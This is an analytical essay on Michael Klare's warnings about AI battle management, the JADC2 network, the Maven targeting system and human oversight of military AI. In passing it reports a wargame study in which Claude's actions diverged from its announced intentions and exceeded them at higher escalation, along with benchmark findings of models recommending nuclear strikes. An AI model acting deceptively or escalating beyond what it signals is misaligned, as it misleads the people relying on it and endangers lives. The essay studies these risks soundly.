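# Michael Klare on AI battle management, JADC2 and "robot generals"

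## Klare's essays and the Pentagon's plan to link its forces

Michael T. Klare is professor emeritus of peace and world security studies at Hampshire College, defense correspondent of *The Nation*, and a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Since 2018 he has written essays about Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect US forces through networks that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Klare expects JADC2 to gradually shift decisions from senior officers to software, which he calls "robot generals". He fears that in a crisis with China or Russia, the system could widen the fighting before anyone had time to stop it.

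Klare's background is in weapons policy rather than computer science, and his most recent book is about how the Pentagon sees climate change. His work on AI draws mostly on officials' speeches and interviews, budget requests and reports to Congress, all of them public, and once on a visit to an exercise.

### The essays in order

Six texts carry the argument.

- December 2018: in *Alexa, Send Nukes* (2018), Klare turned from "killer robots" to headquarters. He argued that battles too fast for people to follow would tempt officers to let machines take over command systems too.
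- April 2020: *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020), written for the journal *Arms Control Today*, brought in JADC2 and its planned connection to nuclear command.
- August 2020: in *Robot Generals*, for the website TomDispatch, he gave the idea its name and described the component programs and a live-fire test. *The Nation* reprinted it the same month as *The Pentagon’s Next Project: Automated War* (2020).
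- July 2023: *The Future of AI Is War* (2023) added budget figures, a second test and the fear that an AI system might "hallucinate" an enemy attack.
- April 2024: *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) was his eyewitness report from an exercise in California.
- March 2026: *AI Goes to War* (2026) started from the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its model Claude. From there Klare went through automated targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

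Klare's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), published by the Arms Control Association, dealt with cyber and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. The Nation ran four of his articles on drones and autonomous weapons between August 2023 and February 2024. The March 2026 essay is still his latest on AI. In late September 2026, The Nation's running list of his work, *Michael T. Klare* (2010), ended with a June 1 piece on Iran and had no titles about AI after March.

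Klare's two main texts of 2020 are four months apart and differ a good deal in tone. In *Arms Control Today*, which has many specialist readers, he conceded that no Pentagon plan for automating nuclear command resembled Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He wrote that JADC2 would probably begin by condensing sensor data and only later advise commanders, though he already predicted a shrinking role for humans. For TomDispatch he wrote that the finished network would leave "the generals with little to do but sit by and watch". Much of the first text describes what officials had announced, while the line about idle generals is a forecast, and the essays do not always make clear which is which.

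### From sensor to order

The terms "command and control," "battle management" and "decision-support system" overlap. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, contains the official definitions of the first two. Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces to carry out a mission. It includes choosing targets and matching weapons to them. Battle management is a narrower part of this work. It means running activities in the field based on the commander's orders, which in practice involves tracking the fight and assigning forces to it. A decision-support system is software that analyzes information and recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. A program can therefore do much of the battle management while an officer retains authority. Klare's central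 claim is that this authority will become a formality.

The Pentagon set out the goals of JADC2 in 2019 and created a team to coordinate it in January 2020. In 2023 it added "Combined" to the name to include allies, so later documents use CJADC2. The plan was meant to solve a long-standing problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)*, each service had built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not exchange data with those of the Navy or Air Force. Officials also argued that a future war might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process of analyzing the situation and issuing commands took days. They often compared JADC2 to the ride-hailing service Uber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Uber's software pairs a rider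 with a suitable driver, and JADC2 would pair a target found by a sensor with a suitable weapon.

Suppose a satellite, a drone and a radio listening post each pick up signs of the same enemy missile launcher. Under the older arrangement, their reports arrive at an operations center on separate screens, and analysts retype them into another system. GAO calls this the "swivel chair" approach, using the military's nickname. Under JADC2, the three reports would travel over shared networks into what the Congressional Research Service calls a cloud-like environment, where software would merge them into a single track on a common map, the fused picture. Other software would then identify the launcher as a target and rank it against others. Another program would compare the weapons within reach, perhaps a fighter, a ship's missile and an artillery battery, and recommend one. Finally, a commander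 would approve the order, and the network would send the coordinates to the unit that will fire.

In the official accounts that Klare quotes, the systems go no further than "recommending" a weapon. In October 2024, however, the Pentagon's coordinating team finished a document setting out twelve required functions for systems under CJADC2, and one of them, in GAO's summary, is to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses". The wording does not specify whether an officer or a program does the selecting. Another function, passing mission-type orders down to subordinate commanders, fits poorly with central machine control, since such orders give a junior officer the aim and leave the method to him or her.

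Klare describes two programs that fit into different parts of the chain. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) belongs mainly to the early steps, collecting data on enemy positions and distributing it to pilots and others. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, described it in 2020 as a data-exchange tool that "provides options". The Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) works nearer the end of the chain. It connects radars to anti-aircraft and missile-defense launchers and gives the launchers firing instructions. Klare wrote in 2020 that the Air Force and its contractors would try to merge the two into one network of every sensor, shooter and commander. By 2023 he was going further than Roper had, predicting that ABMS would send fire instructions straight to weapons, "largely bypassing human control".

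Klare also wrote that the Air Force oversaw all of JADC2. According to GAO, however, the coordinating team, co-chaired by the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's chief AI office, sets common requirements, while each military department runs its own effort: ABMS for the Air Force, Project Convergence for the Army, and Project Overmatch for the Navy.

### Three tests

The Naval Postgraduate School lists two small, early trials of the concept. The first, in December 2019, centered on a simulated cruise missile attack, and the second, in July 2020, linked Air Force aircraft with ships in the Black Sea. Klare takes his evidence from three later events.

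By Klare's account, the Army held a live-fire artillery exercise in Germany in August 2020 using parts of the future network, or stand-ins for them. A ground terminal received satellite images of what he presumed to be Russian troop positions, and an AI program called Prometheus searched the data and selected targets. A second program, SHOT, matched those targets with the best-suited Army weapons available. It sent the match and firing coordinates to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software the Army uses to direct its guns. Human commanders could then decide whether to act on the proposal.

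Software picked the targets and the weapons, and people approved or rejected its choices at the end. The test is good evidence that the Army could automate the middle of the chain. It is much weaker evidence for Klare's claim that in a real war commanders "might just leave everything to the machines", as the designers "clearly intend". Nothing in the sequence he describes shows such an intention. The sequence does show how little people had to do before the final decision, which is a fair reason to ask how much they would know when they made it.

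The second test took place the same month at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, during the first of the Army's Project Convergence field experiments with networked weapons. About 500 Army personnel took part. Sensors in the air and on the ground tracked a simulated enemy and sent the data to computers at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, about a thousand miles away. The computers sent fire instructions back to artillery at Yuma. Klare quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that the entire sequence "was supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds".

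The word "supposedly" is the researchers' own, and the caution is warranted. The twenty-second figure measures how fast data can move and programs can run against a mock enemy at a prepared site. Klare doesn't break it down, so it is unclear how much of the time, if any, a person spent checking the target, and he reports no error rate. Even so, the figure gives some support to his worry about time. If the machines need less than half a minute, any careful human review becomes the slowest part of the process, and a commander under fire has an obvious reason to shorten it.

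Other US services joined Project Convergence in 2021, and allies joined in 2022. After a year's gap, the 2024 edition, Capstone 4, drew about 4,000 participants from five US services and from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and Britain. Klare was one of roughly 20 journalists the Army invited to Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, on March 5. In a briefing tent he watched a giant floor screen on which "red" forces, a stand-in for China, seized islands in the western Pacific and "blue" forces drove them out, while real units maneuvered between Hawaii and Texas. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, deputy commander of the Army Futures Command, told the visitors that an electronic "bridge" had let sensors from each service pass data to a shooter in every service.

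A senior officer of the command running the exercise made that claim. The press saw briefings and demonstrations, but much of the rest was off limits. Klare's report is most useful for its account of the mood. He wrote that officers talked a great deal about speed and "information dominance" and very little about the dangers of relying on AI. He noted the Pentagon's assurance that humans would stay "in the loop", but came away believing that human control was "diminishing rapidly". He reported no case from Pendleton in which a system fired, or issued an order, without a person's approval.

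### One network or many

In *The Future of AI Is War*, Klare asked readers to think of ABMS, JADC2, Convergence and Overmatch as building blocks of a "Skynet-like mega-network" that would command all US forces, including the nuclear ones. Pentagon officials described JADC2 to GAO in almost the opposite way, as a concept to guide the spending of many separate organizations. The coordinating team's briefing papers from 2020 to 2024 rule out both a program built around a "singular box, platform, or system" and any single defined end-state. Klare wrote in 2024 of a system "linking all US military units", whereas GAO wrote of "selected U.S. assets".

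The grander version of JADC2 in Klare's essays came from the Pentagon itself, which first promoted the plan as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". In March 2024 General Randy George, the Army chief of staff, was still telling reporters at Camp Pendleton that the force would rely on "any sensor, any shooter" and tie them together. But by the time of the 2025 audit, a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regarded the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful, and officials of the chief AI office said the department would have no single data store or integration layer.

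The Pentagon's account of the architecture is therefore more accurate than Klare's. No existing machine could take command of all American forces, and nobody has planned or budgeted for one. But much of Klare's argument does not depend on the mega-network. A commander can defer to a targeting program that serves one corps as easily as to one that serves the whole military, and the progress has been in the separate programs.

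### What existed by late 2026

Klare reported requests of $231 million for ABMS in fiscal 2023 and $1.4 billion for JADC2 in fiscal 2024. GAO put the CJADC2 request for 2025 at slightly more than $1.4 billion.

Tools for finding and processing targets were further along than the network meant to connect them. By the 2025 audit, the Pentagon's chief AI office had run twelve of its Global Information Dominance Experiments on live data, roughly one every three months. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that data-sharing methods from one of these experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. Central Command also has the Maven Smart System, a targeting and mapping program from Palantir. Klare inferred that US forces had used it in the 2026 strikes on Iran's leaders, writing that it was "hard to imagine" they had not.

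The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own experiments, called Scarlet Dragon. Its targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and officials told GAO they believed more advanced AI could raise that to 5,000. Spread over 24 hours, that would be an increase from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds. The higher number is only a hope, and a large staff could share the load, but the figure is still a better guide to where the work is heading than the Skynet comparison.

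The Pentagon's effort to link its forces went badly. GAO found that it had no framework for guiding investments toward CJADC2 or measuring progress, and officials at several regional and functional commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. Some obstacles were technical, such as proprietary software interfaces and a growing dependence on one supplier. Others came from law and habit. Command data tends to be highly classified, and the intelligence agencies often do not share theirs. Working with allies adds further obstacles. If Australia and Japan have no data-sharing agreement with each other, for example, the United States cannot put both on one network, even if it has an agreement with each. GAO concluded that the services would reach CJADC2 far more slowly on their own, "if at all". It made three recommendations, all of which it still listed as open in February 2026.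 Two months later, *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the military magazine The Watch, called CJADC2 a cornerstone of American and allied plans.

The Army has made the most progress in the field. It has given three divisions and a brigade mostly commercial radios, antennas and handheld devices as a stopgap, and it is building a successor, Next Generation Command and Control, with a shared data layer that AI tools can draw on. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) puts the successor's cost through fiscal 2026 at about $3.3 billion. Two divisions have prototypes of the software, and one of them, the 4th Infantry Division, took its version to Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026) shows a company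 commander using it there on July 24. In a trial earlier in the year, Army testers had judged the communications links resilient but noted that the trial had not fully stressed them. They left tests under simulated degraded or denied communications, which any war with China or Russia would bring, for later events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it has no detailed schedule and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

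Political pressure for speed has increased. On January 9, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, and an AI Acceleration Strategy followed three days later. In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), who are critics of the policy, describe the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects". These include AI support for battlefield decisions and systems for turning intelligence into military action as quickly as possible, with results due in months rather than years. They object that the memorandum contains no real guidance on compliance with the laws of war. The strategy favors software that proposes targets and plans to an officer, which was already advancing. Buying it faster will not resolve the problems with classification rules and missing agreements between allies that GAO found were holding back the larger network.

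## "Robot generals": how machine advice could become machine command

Klare's argument does not need anyone to hand a computer the power to give orders. It can start from software of the kind the Pentagon is already using, which proposes targets and plans to an officer who decides. In August 2020 Klare described how such an officer might lose control anyway:

1. Satellites, radars, drones and listening posts produce more data than a general's staff can absorb.
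2. Combat leaves less time to decide. Battles that once took days or weeks could take hours, or even minutes.
3. Commanders who cannot analyze the battlefield themselves will therefore rely on algorithms for what the Congressional Research Service called "a menu of viable courses of action".
4. Without time to question the menu, they will end up endorsing what the machine chooses and become, in Klare's word, "superfluous".

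Hardly anyone disputes the point about data. Klare recounts that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that drone crews would not have to search video for insurgent hideouts. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), Maven has since added phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. No staff could read all of that unaided, so they have to rely on software to some extent. The claim about time is doubtful, and so is the inference that people who use a menu of options will approve whatever is on it.

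In 2018, before he wrote about JADC2, Klare took up "hyperwar", a term for battles between swarms of AI-guided weapons that move too fast for commanders to follow. He quoted John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, who foresaw "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the work of waging war. People would give broad instructions, and machines would do the planning and adapt as the fight went on. Klare also gave jamming as a reason for automating command, since an enemy might cut the links between headquarters and the front just as events were moving too fast for the staff. Jamming is an odd reason to want a robot general, though, because it would cut off a computer at headquarters as surely as a human there. It is a better reason to give more freedom to junior officers, or to the weapons.

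Klare did not expect any of this soon. He wrote that machines might take years, "possibly decades", to replace people in critical military decisions.

### Two meanings of "robot general"

Klare uses "robot general" to mean either a human officer who formally decides but in practice rubber-stamps the machine's advice, or a system with the authority to order attacks itself. The second is machine command.

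Klare's article in *Arms Control Today* is mostly about humans rubber-stamping machines' advice. He disclaims any likeness to Skynet and allows that humans might keep "the final authority" to launch nuclear weapons, but he worries that machines would by then have assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the possible responses. Computers give orders of their own only in a scenario near the end, which he calls "possible to imagine".

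The August 2020 essay also starts with commanders endorsing a machine's decisions. A few paragraphs later, Klare has JADC2 detect a threatening move after a clash off Taiwan or in the Baltic and "immediately launch an all-out attack". The four steps don't lead to this outcome, because the attack still needs an officer's approval, however carelessly given. Somebody would have to remove that step by changing both the policy and the wiring before the software could attack unprompted. The 2018 essay makes a similar jump. In March 2026 Klare was closer to rubber-stamping again, warning that AI might generate "excessively escalatory courses of action" and deter leaders from looking for alternatives.

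The two claims need different evidence. Evidence of rubber-stamping would include how long officers spend on each recommendation, how often they refuse one, whether they catch errors that testers have planted, and whether they have any source of information besides the system. Machine command would require evidence such as an order delegating authority to software, or a test in which a headquarters program sent out an attack order that nobody had approved. Klare has no example of machine command. In the artillery test in Germany, which he describes in most detail, a person made the final choice.

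Klare's best evidence for machine command is a 2016 remark by Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Work said the United States would "not delegate lethal authority" to a machine, but added that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete. Klare was right to notice the second half of that answer, because it describes a condition under which the policy might change. Ten years later, there is still no public sign that the policy has changed.

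### Thirty minutes and five minutes

Klare's most striking figure for the loss of time concerns nuclear warning. In "Robot Generals", he wrote that leaders once had up to 30 minutes to judge whether a reported missile attack was real, and that hypersonic missiles could cut this to five. His *Arms Control Today* article explains that the 30 minutes is for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), while the five minutes is for missiles with ranges above 500 kilometers, aimed at targets such as air-defense radars and command posts. The two figures therefore involve different distances as well as different weapons.

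A hypersonic missile's flight time depends heavily on the distance it travels. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 kilometers per second. At that speed, a missile covers 500 kilometers in about five minutes but needs more than an hour and a half to cover 10,000. An ICBM makes the longer trip in about half an hour, at an average of more than five kilometers per second, so by Klare's own definition ICBMs have always been hypersonic. A new glide weapon that matched an ICBM's speed over the same distance would also take about half an hour. Short flights were already possible in the 1980s, when American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes.

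Hypersonic gliders make warning harder in other ways. They fly lower than ballistic missiles, so the curve of the Earth hides them from ground radars for longer, and they can maneuver, which keeps their target uncertain. Satellites still detect the heat of their launch. A president could therefore learn of an attack as early as before but learn where it was heading later than before. Klare's five minutes is a fair figure for a base or command post close to the enemy in a regional war, but it does not show that the time to judge an attack on the American mainland has fallen by five-sixths.

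Even when time is short, faster analysis can give a commander more time to think. Suppose a warning comes ten minutes before impact and the staff needs eight minutes to analyze it, leaving the commander two minutes to think. If software does the analysis in one minute, the commander has nine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes this point about military AI in general. It suggests that AI could free people for higher-level choices such as compliance with the laws of war, though only "in a perfect world". Brookings (2020) makes a related argument from economics, separating prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgment, which means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. It argues that as machines make prediction easier, human judgment is likely to become both more valuable and harder. On this view,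 staff at a headquarters full of AI might find it more difficult to reach a decision, which is nearly the opposite of Klare's forecast.

The objection is strongest when the enemy sets the pace. A side attacking at its own pace can use the minutes it saves to strike more targets instead of thinking longer, and the United States seems to have often done so in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that he called this "using AI at scale". That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Stanley presented the pace as an achievement and did not suggest that Iran had forced it. Klare usually describes time compression as something that new weapons and rival powers impose on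 commanders, but here much of it looks self-imposed.

### Do soldiers defer to machines?

The last step of Klare's argument rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. He expects it of "stressed-out decision-makers" and cites a 2018 study from the research organization RAND, which predicted that commanders would come to treat an AI's suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers. Researchers have since run experiments on military personnel, and most of the results fit poorly with Klare's argument.

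Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each did ten rounds, with either seven or ten seconds to look, and in most rounds then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers after seeing it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

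In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

The study also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than deference, but this figure is less reliable. It counts every case in which a cadet did not switch, and the total number of trials suggests that it includes many in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed.

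Another result fits Klare's worry better. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This is sensible, but it implies that deference will grow with a system's reputation. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be more likely to miss a rare mistake by a targeting program that has been right for months.

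The larger study, an Israeli one called *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and used a working replica of a real military targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the idea of such a bias so often that it "risks becoming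 conventional wisdom". He also warns against relying too much on a single study.

That caution is needed because he describes a comparison of trust in two sources. Soldiers can trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve most of its recommendations. Neither experiment put anyone through weeks of recommendations while superiors pressed for speed. The West Point test also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A similar error may matter most when a commander chooses from a menu of options, since the harm can come from the software leaving one out.

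People can also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Klare's essays treat stress as a reason officers defer to machines, but in this case it seems to have led them to reject the machine's answer.

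### Maven in use

In March 2026, Klare could only infer that US forces had used the Maven Smart System in strikes on Iran's leaders. Pentagon officials have since confirmed that it was used in the campaign against Iran, but not that it was used in those strikes. The system has spread quickly. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a plan to extend it to thousands of users at five commands. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion. By January 2026 about 50,000 people were using Maven, and by September more than 100,000 were, according to a senior official quoted by Harper. A memo in March ordered that Maven become a program of record, which has a lasting place in the budget.

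Maven is about as strong as evidence could be that commanders will rely on machine advice, but it is much weaker evidence that they will rubber-stamp it. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on press reports, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in Iran "for decision in minutes that used to take hours or days". Somebody senior was still deciding, but the Pentagon has not published how many of Maven's recommendations officers turned down or how long they looked at each one. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a large staff reviewed the 13,000 strikes carefully or officers hardly reviewed them at all.

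Two facts somewhat favor Klare's view. First, in earlier work by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of that reduction evidently came from having fewer people look at the targets. Second, Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. That is convenient, but an officer who doubts what Maven shows may have fewer places to check it.

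In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes its account of Maven's role from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A human gave the order, as the rules require, but an outsider could not call this rubber-stamping without knowing whether he checked what was in the vehicle, or had time to.

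Accounts from Gaza are no clearer. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the Israeli study itself mentions reports of operators approving targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept for targets. If so, the fault lay with the commanders who set a loose standard in advance, and more attentive operators would not have fixed the problem.

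Shereshevsky warns that AI could increase destruction even if officers do not defer to it. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find more targets. In his illustration, a human staff identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Officers could study each one properly and still destroy far more than before. His argument is theoretical and he offers no data, but it fits the Iran figures at least as well as Klare's account does.

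### Directive 3000.09 and the human "in the loop"

The Pentagon's main rule on machines and lethal force, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Klare reports that many analysts find this wording too loose. "Appropriate" could mean approving each shot or only launching the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

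The directive's larger gap on robot generals is that it governs weapons, which Maven is not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, because officials presume that such software leaves human judgment intact. They think this presumption is false. In their example, an analyst asks a system for targets and receives a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. When the chosen target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk, perhaps conscientiously, but they rely on the list, ranking and harm estimate that the software supplied.

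This is a better version of Klare's third and fourth steps than his own, because it doesn't depend on an officer being lazy or having a five-minute deadline. It also means the Pentagon could fully comply with Directive 3000.09 while officers routinely rubber-stamped the machine's advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support, with a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and logs that investigators can audit. The logs would also provide the evidence now missing about Maven.

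The Pentagon says humans remain responsible. Officials including Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, gave assurances that people would stay "in the loop" for critical combat decisions. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) are both former Pentagon officials, and Plumb ran the AI office that led CJADC2. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, they argue that people who would slow adoption misunderstand the existing guardrails, including human oversight and accountability, and that the tools make operators faster and more accurate. Toh and Ayoub reply that many such claims remain untested, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

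Klare answered Hicks from what he had seen at Camp Pendleton in 2024, where he sensed a drive to speed up military AI "at any cost". But the concrete details in his report mostly concern drones. An Army official told him about swarms that needed "very limited control from a human operator", and a general said that the use of unmanned systems had grown tenfold since the previous exercise. These details are good reasons to worry about autonomous weapons, but they do not show that generals were making fewer decisions.

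Klare thought the 2026 quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon mattered most for what it revealed about the military's uses of AI. He took the company's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons as a sign that official assurances were not enough. But Claude was reportedly already in use inside Maven, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop a model from recommending targets to an officer.

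## Why Klare expects machines to misjudge a crisis

An officer who defers to a machine does harm only if the machine's advice is bad. In his two main texts of 2020, published more than two years before ChatGPT, Klare explained why he expected bad advice from machine-learning programs in general. In 2026 he added that language models, the kind of AI that produces text, favor escalation in war games. His 2020 reasons are mostly arguments about what software lacks, but researchers have tested the 2026 claim many times.

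### Five sources of error

Klare starts with malfunctions that nobody can anticipate or explain. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples, so engineers cannot read it and find the faulty line of code. An image program might label a fishing fleet as landing craft, and a planning program that relies on that label would then recommend a strike on the fleet.

His later essays add "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, object to the word because a language model always predicts which words are likely to come next, whether or not the result is true, so a false output is not a malfunction. If they are right, the problem is harder to solve than Klare suggests, because there is no fault to repair. A model summarizing overnight reports could add a ship movement that none of them mentions,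 in the same confident prose as the rest.

There is now some evidence that these models can give inconsistent answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same crisis questions five times each. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Part of this variation comes from a randomness setting that users can turn down.

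An enemy can also fool, or "spoof", the software. Decoy launchers parked in view of a satellite could make a program report an attack that nobody is preparing, and camouflage could hide a real one. An enemy can also send false signals of intent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models on such signals in simulated nuclear crises, in which three models played the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, they announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. At low stakes, Anthropic's Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had said it would. Its opponents had a record of this pattern and still failed to adjust. No people played, so the experiment can't show whether human leaders would have recognized the pattern sooner.

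Klare's main objection is that machines cannot judge intent or context. A sudden movement of enemy troops could mean an attack, a bluff or a routine rotation, and all three might look the same from above. An analyst may know that the enemy announced an exercise last month, or that its president is about to host a summit. A program that receives only sensor data lacks this information, and Klare thinks it "may assume the worst".

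Klare expects training to make the software even more likely to predict an attack, because American officers will choose the scenarios it learns from, and officers prepare for surprise attacks. He compares this to facial recognition that works badly on Black women because its makers trained it mostly on white men. If half the troop movements in the training scenarios lead to an attack, but only one in a thousand real ones does, the program's starting estimate of the chance of an attack will be 500 times too high.

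Klare has no evidence about which scenarios the Pentagon uses. But language models may pick up a similar bias even if no officer introduces it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and acknowledge that nobody knows how models weigh such material.

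Finally, no war between two nuclear-armed states has ever gone nuclear. Klare quotes a warning that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably reveal an imminent nuclear first strike. Designers therefore have to invent their examples, which gives their own biases more influence. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a program's estimate that there is a 90 percent chance of attack. It is a weaker reason to prefer generals, who have no experience of nuclear war either, and it hardly applies to conventional targeting, where the Pentagon has years of data.

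### A clash off Taiwan

In Klare's 2020 example, American and Chinese warships clash off Taiwan, or American and Russian patrols clash in a Baltic state. Neither side planned the fighting, and the leaders would normally seek a cease-fire. But JADC2 detects "some enemy move", interprets it as an imminent threat, and attacks with planes, missiles and artillery before anyone can negotiate.

Klare doesn't specify the move, but it could be China driving its mobile missile launchers out of their bases after the clash because it fears an American strike on them. Satellites photograph the launchers leaving, and the software combines the images with intercepted radio traffic. In most of its training scenarios, launchers dispersed shortly before they fired, so it reports a probable attack within the hour. It then matches American weapons to the launchers and ranks an immediate strike as the best option.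 In the Baltic version, a Russian brigade moving up to relieve another could set off the same sequence.

Up to this point, the software has only made calculations. For events to end as Klare describes, it must also send the order to fire, which requires the authority to act. No American headquarters program is publicly known to have that authority. Erskine and Miller give examples of automated self-defense, such as drones at sea and responses to cyberattacks, but these are much narrower than a network that attacks across a whole theater.

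If the system only advised, the same mistaken report would go to an admiral, who would have a chance to stop the attack. She could ask for another source, ask Washington whether Beijing had been in touch, or wait. The error would still be dangerous, because the system might offer her only strikes, with a countdown beside them. If she accepted the first option, the strike would destroy the launchers and probably end the chance of a cease-fire, as in Klare's version.

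### Petrov, and people who did not doubt

Klare's example of a person rejecting bad advice is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a warning center in September 1983. The warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles (five, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025)). Petrov was unsure and waited before informing his superiors, then told them he believed, correctly, that it was a computer error. Klare concludes that machines "are not capable of such doubts or hesitations".

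Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that Petrov realized a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, since a handful of missiles would provoke retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. A programmer could easily turn that into a rule, and software can report low confidence. But it would have been hard to program in advance Petrov's recognition, under pressure and against prevailing doctrine, that this consideration should decide the matter. The article leaves open whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. Asking a current model would not settle it, since the story is almost certainly in its training data.

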